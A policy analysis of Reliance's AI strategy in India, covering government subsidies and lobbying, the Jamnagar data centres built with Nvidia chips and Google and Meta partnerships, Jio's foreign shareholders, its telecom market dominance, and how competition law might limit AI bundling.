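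TelecomLive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* reports that Vaishnaw said in February the new phase would focus on research and on spreading AI through the economy, especially among small and medium-sized businesses. The government had announced no Cabinet approval for it by early December 2026, and was still buying GPU time under the first phase in October. The government has spent little of the first phase's outlay, so a larger one would not guarantee more support.

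### Support outside the mission

Reliance has been open about the help it wants for data centres. In February 2022, when the telecom regulator was consulting on how to encourage them, Reliance Jio Infocomm used its *Comments on Consultation Paper* (2022) to ask for incentives including exemptions from duties, rebates on sales and property taxes, subsidised electricity and cheap land. For smaller cities, it suggested that the state refund all stamp duty, and refund goods and services tax for eight years. It also wanted officials to treat an application as approved if they missed a deadline for deciding it.

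Jio asked for these benefits for every data-centre company, and said that similar rules should apply to all of them. Another of its requests was more clearly in its own interest. Jio, a licensed telecom company, said that only such companies should be allowed to lay fibre to data centres. It argued that private networks would make it unprofitable for telecom companies to build their own, and would escape the system that lets the authorities intercept communications.

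The filing also connects data localisation to Reliance's business more directly than Ambani's speeches do. Jio asked the government to strictly enforce the data-protection bill's provisions on keeping data in India, and said this would "also enable growth of domestic DCs" (data centres).

The government's budget that month had already given data centres "infrastructure status", which Jio hoped would help data-centre companies borrow for longer and at lower rates. The status is a documented benefit to the sector, but it doesn't show how much Reliance has saved, and a company with Reliance's credit could probably borrow cheaply anyway.

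The 2026 Union Budget went further by offering tax cuts to foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. Takshashila expects these cuts to raise demand much more than the IndiaAI Mission will. The foreign companies would receive the tax savings first, but an Indian landlord would gain if the savings led more of them to rent space, or made them willing to pay more for it. Reliance is well placed to gain this way, since it is developing a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar with Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026). But foreign companies will not pay Reliance rent for data centres they build themselves, and Google is investing $15 billion in its own AI hub in Andhra Pradesh and Amazon $8.3 billion in a data centre in Maharashtra.

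A Reliance company with a suitable project might also qualify for a loan from the government's research and innovation fund, although there is no sign yet that one has borrowed from it. The fund, worth Rs 1 lakh crore (Rs 1 trillion) over six years, will lend to private companies at low or zero interest through intermediaries. AI is one of its priorities, alongside clean energy, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its budget for 2026-27 is Rs 20,000 crore, twenty times that of the IndiaAI Mission, but it has been slow to start, and the government cut its 2025-26 budget from Rs 20,000 crore to Rs 3,000 crore.

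State governments can also offer land, electricity and tax relief, but it is unclear what Gujarat and Andhra Pradesh have given Reliance's AI projects. In September 2026 Gujarat started a scheme that gives its departments, public institutions and selected start-ups access to shared GPUs (IANS, *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects*, 2026). The scheme could create customers for a local provider, but it is not a grant to Reliance.

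State incentives deserve more scrutiny than the GPU subsidy because even a small discount on electricity saves a data centre a lot of money. The first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar would use about 1.05 billion units (kilowatt-hours) a year at full load, so a discount of one rupee per unit would save Rs 105 crore a year, twice the public contribution to Jio's GPU rentals in the example above. Reliance plans to use its own solar power, so a discount on the normal tariff might not help it. But if that power travels over the public grid, a waiver of grid charges could save a similar amount.

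## How Indian is Reliance's AI, and what do critics fear from its size?

Reliance's AI is Indian in location, mostly Indian in ownership and largely foreign in technology. Reliance is building data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat, but Nvidia designs the chips, and the main models it offers customers come from Google and Meta. Critics of Reliance's size fear that it will use its phone network, shops and television channels to dominate Indian AI. That fear is stronger for AI distribution than for computing, where Reliance has serious rivals.

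| Part of Reliance's AI | Is it in India? | Do Indians own it? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 megawatts at Jamnagar | Yes | Yes, through Reliance | Reliance, though it needs Nvidia for new chips |
| 168 megawatts at Jamnagar for Meta | Yes | Reliance provides the site, but Meta may own the chips | Meta decides what runs there |
| Google AI Pro for Jio users | Unclear | No | Google |
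| Venture with Meta to sell Llama models | Yes, Reliance promises | Reliance holds 70 per cent of the venture, but the models are Meta's | The venture controls its copies, and Meta controls new versions |

### Two data centres at Jamnagar

Reliance's own data centre comes closest to passing all three tests. Akash Ambani told Reliance Industries' June 2026 shareholder meeting that the first 120 megawatts would start operating by the end of the year, using solar power from Kutch. The centre does not appear to have opened by early December.

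He also said Reliance was bringing in a first fleet of Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to more than 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. At full operation, the 120 megawatts could provide the equivalent of over 200,000 H100s. These figures compare the chips' speed at inference (running finished models), so they do not show how many chips Reliance has bought. A GB300 processor can draw about 1,400 watts, so 120 megawatts could power at most about 85,000 of them, and fewer because cooling also uses power. That would still be far more computing power than the whole IndiaAI Mission offers.

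Reliance's weak point is its lack of control over its future supply of chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's purchases of advanced chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before the caps applied. A similar rule could stop Reliance from expanding Jamnagar, but it would not shut down the chips already there, so owning them gives India some protection that renting computing abroad does not.

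The data centre for Meta is 40 per cent larger than this first phase and serves a different purpose. Reliance Industries promised in *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) to deliver 168 megawatts within two years, with an option to expand. Reliance will design, build and run the site and supply its renewable power. Meta will lease the entire capacity and cover the operating costs, according to Indian Chemical News' *Reliance and Meta partner to build India's first AI-enabled data centre* (2026). The computing will serve Meta's global infrastructure, including its core business. Reliance has not said who will own the chips, though in a lease like this the tenant usually owns them.

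Reliance described the deal as "aligned with the Government of India's priorities", which it said treat data centres as strategic national infrastructure and aim to attract global investment. That description is partly fair, since the government does offer foreign cloud companies tax cuts to use Indian data centres. But the project only helps India attract foreign computing and does not help it control AI. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, attributes the deal to the search for cheaper power and land. Ambani said India cannot afford to rent intelligence, but in this deal Reliance will lease out the facility and an American company will produce the intelligence.

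Outlook Money reports that Reliance is developing its gigawatt-scale data centre at Jamnagar in partnership with Google Cloud. Reliance Industries also announced in *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025) that it would help Indian organisations get access to TPUs, Google's AI chips. It presented this as part of its plan for "sovereign compute capabilities", though Google designs the TPUs and controls their supply.

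### The models come from California

In October 2025 Reliance and Google began giving Jio users 18 months of Google AI Pro, a subscription that includes Google's Gemini models and two terabytes of storage. They started with people aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans and promised to extend the offer to every Jio customer. Akash Ambani said that by June 2026 it was available to hundreds of millions.

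Reliance values the offer at Rs 35,100 a user, or Rs 1,950 a month. This list price is a poor measure of what the subscription is worth to most Indians, since Jio earns only about Rs 219 a month from its average customer. The first subscriptions will run out around the end of April 2027. By then, Google will have had a year and a half to become part of users' routines, and they will have to pay, lose the service or hope for another free offer.

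Reliance also helps Google sell Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for companies, and will build its own software agents to run inside that product. Reliance may own these agents, but they will depend on a platform that Google can change or reprice.

The joint venture with Meta gives Reliance more control. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The venture can therefore run a copy on Indian machines, retrain it on a client's documents and keep using it if relations with Meta break down. But it cannot make Meta publish a better version, so an Indian business that built everything on Llama could still fall behind.

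Reliance has not announced a leading general-purpose model that it trained itself. In June Akash Ambani named five planned services, including JioHealthIQ for medical support and JioKrishiIQ for farmers, but did not identify the models they would use. He said Jio was building AI "natively in Indian languages", unlike global companies that start in English. That would be an achievement if Jio is training its own models, but the claim is hard to assess until Jio names them. JioHotstar, the group's streaming service, uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to help viewers find programmes.

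### Who owns Jio

Jio Platforms is under Indian control, but foreign investors hold large minority stakes. According to Outlook Business, the draft prospectus of June 2026 listed Reliance's stake as 66.43 per cent, Meta's as 9.98 per cent and Google's as 7.73 per cent. Other holders included Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and the American investment firm KKR.

Jio listed on 28 October 2026 at Rs 1,358 a share, 21 per cent above the issue price. Khan (2026), in *Jio lists at 21% premium, becomes India’s second most valuable listed firm*, reported that this made it worth Rs 12.5 lakh crore (Rs 12.5 trillion), second only to Reliance among listed Indian companies. No existing investor sold shares in the offering, so the new shares, about 2.9 per cent of the enlarged company, slightly diluted every existing stake. I calculate that Reliance now owns about 64.5 per cent, Meta 9.7 per cent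 and Google 7.5 per cent.

Meta and Google paid Rs 43,574 crore and Rs 33,737 crore for their stakes in 2020, according to The Week. At the listing price, the stakes were worth about Rs 1.21 lakh crore and Rs 94,000 crore, nearly triple what the companies paid. Ambani had objected in 2018 to foreign companies taking wealth from Indian data, but he later sold two of the companies he had in mind a share of the profit from India's largest mobile network.

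These stakes do not let Meta or Google outvote Reliance, but they may still affect the company's decisions. Google supplies Jio's main consumer AI product and Meta supplies models for businesses, so a Jio model that competed with either one's products would take customers from a shareholder.

The listing will directly fund little AI investment. Jio Platforms raised Rs 30,188 crore and set aside Rs 27,500 crore of it to repay debt, according to Zerodha. Most of the AI investment also happens elsewhere in the group. Jio's head of strategy told investors that Reliance Intelligence, a subsidiary of Reliance Industries, would develop the AI and the infrastructure, then sell through Jio.

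### How good is the defence of foreign partners?

Supporters of Reliance's approach argue that foreign chips and models are unavoidable for now. They are right about chips, because no Indian company makes a processor that could replace the GB300. The chip plant Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat will use much older manufacturing technology.

The argument is weaker for models. Sarvam AI and other Indian developers are training their own, and anyone can adapt the open models that companies in America, China and France publish. Reliance could have built its free offer to Jio users around one of these. It chose Gemini, which is probably better for most tasks. Users benefit from that choice today, but India gives up some control because Google sets the terms for using Gemini.

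A second defence is that hosting AI in India gives the country more legal control and skills. As with data storage, a local site makes court orders easier to enforce, but the benefit is much smaller when an American company controls the system. India could cut off Meta's data centre from its electricity or staff, but that would be a crude way to influence an AI company.

Engineers at Jamnagar will gain valuable industrial experience in powering, cooling and running very large data centres, including one cooled with desalinated seawater. This work will not teach them how to train a frontier model, which Meta will do with its own researchers.

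Reliance also promises that business customers will keep ownership and control of their data and intellectual property, according to Muthoot Securities' *Reliance to commission first phase of sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). Akash Ambani added a promise of "full model transparency and portability". Portability is believable for Llama, because a company can move its adapted copy to another host if the contract allows. An agent built inside Gemini Enterprise would be harder to move. Full transparency is not possible for either, since Meta does not publish everything it used to train Llama and Google keeps Gemini's weights secret.

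The promise is for enterprises. The hundreds of millions of people who use Jio's phones and shops have no equivalent, although Ambani defended their ownership in 2018.

### What happened in telecoms

Critics point to Jio's rise in mobile telecoms as a warning for AI. The magazine The Caravan has alleged that the government and the regulator changed telecom rules in Jio's favour. Several decisions did help it:

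- Jio offered free service from September 2016 to March 2017, although promotional offers could last only 90 days. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) accepted the second half as a new offer because it had a lower daily data limit.
- In October 2017 TRAI cut the fee that an operator pays when its customer calls someone on another network, from 14 paise a minute to 6. This helped Jio, whose customers made more such calls than they received.
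- In February 2018 TRAI restricted below-cost pricing by operators with "significant market power", and stopped counting data traffic when it decided who had such power. Jio carried a lot of traffic but had less than the 30 per cent of subscribers or revenue that the new test required, so the rule bound its older rivals first.

R.S. Sharma, TRAI's chairman at the time, denied favouring any company, and TRAI defended its decisions as good for competition and consumers. Jio accused the older operators of protecting their own interests. Both replies have some merit, since high call fees protect established networks from new ones, and TRAI later postponed their abolition by a year, which cost Jio money. The 2018 pricing rule is harder to defend, and the telecom appeals tribunal struck down its main provisions that December. None of this proves that TRAI acted to help Jio, but taken together its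 decisions were very favourable to a new entrant.

Before Jio listed, Reliance persuaded regulators to ease the rules for share offerings, according to The Week's *Inside Project Jupiter* (2026). Any of the largest companies may now sell as little as 2.5 per cent of its shares when it lists, half the previous minimum. Jio sold about 2.9 per cent. The lobbying was legal, but it shows that Reliance can get a national rule changed when it needs to.

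India had about ten mobile operators when Jio launched. It now has three large private operators (Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea) and the state-owned BSNL. Jio has 42 per cent of mobile subscribers and 43 per cent of the home-broadband market, and carries 60 per cent of data traffic, according to the investment bank Nomura, quoted in IANS's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026).

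Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. Jio's 42 per cent share of subscribers contributes 1,764, and Airtel's share is many times the slightly more than 6 per cent needed to take India past the threshold. Jio's prices contributed to this concentration, as did a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that left Vodafone Idea with enormous debts to the government.

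Nomura calls Jio the "price setter" and recommends the shares partly because it expects the listing to push Jio towards steady price rises that its rivals can follow. Critics see such price rises as the last step in a pattern they fear in AI, in which a company with a profitable parent gives a service away, outlasts its competitors and then raises the price.

### How Reliance could shut out AI start-ups

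Suppose a start-up sells a Tamil-language tutor for Rs 199 a month. Students on Jio already get Gemini free, and Jio plans its own service, JioLearnIQ. Even if the start-up's tutor is better, the start-up has to persuade students to look for it and to pay Rs 199 a month for the difference. Investors may refuse to fund the start-up even if the free offer will end in 2027, because it could run out of money before then.

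Jio can also put AI inside phone calls, where other companies can't. In June it demonstrated an assistant that joins a call when a customer says "Hey Jio", with nothing to download. The assistant can summarise the conversation, order food or book a taxi. Jio carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day, and independent developers have no similar access to them. If the assistant becomes popular, Jio will influence which restaurant app or taxi company gets the order, and could charge companies to be chosen.

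Reliance also has a large amount of customer data. By September 2026 the group had 542 million Jio subscribers, more than 400 million registered retail customers and 440 million monthly users of JioHotstar, according to Reliance Industries' transcript of its October 2026 results presentation. Many of these are the same people, which makes the records more useful, because a company that knows what a household watches, what it buys and how much it spends on its phone service could train a better shopping assistant than one that has data from only one app.

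This is a risk, but there is little public evidence that Reliance has already combined the data to build AI. The businesses belong to separate companies, and Jio Platforms does not own JioHotstar or the shopping sites JioMart and AJIO. From May 2027, the data-protection law will generally require them to get consent for a specific purpose before using personal data in a new way. That may not be much of an obstacle, since people tend to agree when an app they need asks for consent.

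Other companies are giving AI away too. Airtel offered its customers a free year of the AI search service Perplexity in July 2025, and OpenAI made its cheaper ChatGPT subscription free in India for a year that November. The Tamil tutor would face free competition even without Jio. Much of the pressure on Indian start-ups comes from American companies that want Indian users, and Jio gives one of these companies unusually good access to those users.

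### The case for letting Reliance grow

Jio's customers have gained a great deal. The average user now uses 44.2 gigabytes a month and pays Jio Rs 218.8, or about Rs 5 a gigabyte even if the whole bill is counted as data. TRAI put the average price at Rs 269 a gigabyte in 2014. Prices could double and still be a small fraction of what they were before Jio. Improving technology would have made data cheaper without Jio, but probably not so fast.

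AI also needs amounts of capital that few Indian companies can raise. Reliance invested Rs 6.48 lakh crore across its businesses in the five years to March 2026, which it says was almost a third of all investment by India's 50 largest companies. If regulators kept Reliance out of AI computing, foreign companies would probably fill much of the gap.

They would have competitors, so a start-up that finds Jamnagar's prices too high should have alternatives. Tata Consultancy Services is building AI data centres and has signed OpenAI as a customer. The Adani Group and Airtel are partners in Google's AI hub in Andhra Pradesh, and Yotta offers 17 times as many processors as Jio through the IndiaAI Mission. Entrepreneur India's *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-focused 168 MW Data Centre in Gujarat* reports new investment in Airtel's data-centre business Nxtra and a plan by the smaller Techno Digital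 to spend nearly $1 billion on up to 250 megawatts of capacity.

These rivals do much less to limit Reliance's power over distribution. Yotta and Adani can sell computing to the Tamil tutor, but they can't put the tutor on 542 million phones. Only Airtel comes close to that reach, and it has its own bundles to promote.

### What competition law can do

India's Competition Act allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position. In June 2017 the Competition Commission of India dismissed Airtel's complaint that Jio's free service was predatory. It reasoned that Jio, with under 7 per cent of subscribers, was not dominant. This reasoning is standard, but under it the ban on abuse did not apply while Jio was giving its service away, when rivals said the damage occurred.

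Jio would find that defence harder to use today. The Act also forbids a company from using dominance in one market to enter another or protect its position there, which is close to what critics fear from AI bundles. A complainant would still have to prove that Jio is dominant in telecoms, despite Airtel's strength, and that the bundle harms competition. Such cases can take years, and a start-up may fail before one is decided.

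The draft Digital Competition Bill, which the government published in March 2024, would set rules in advance. It would let the Commission designate very large digital companies and stop them from favouring their own products, tying services together unnecessarily or combining users' data across services without consent. Reliance is easily large enough to be designated, but the draft applies only to listed services, such as online marketplaces, messaging, video-sharing and cloud computing. The list omits telecom networks and AI assistants, so the bill might cover Reliance's marketplace, JioMart, but not its assistant, "Hey Jio".

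Technology companies and some start-ups objected that the bill would discourage investment, and the government had not introduced it in Parliament by late 2025. The Commission published a study of AI markets that October and mostly recommended softer measures, such as having companies audit their own AI systems for competition problems.
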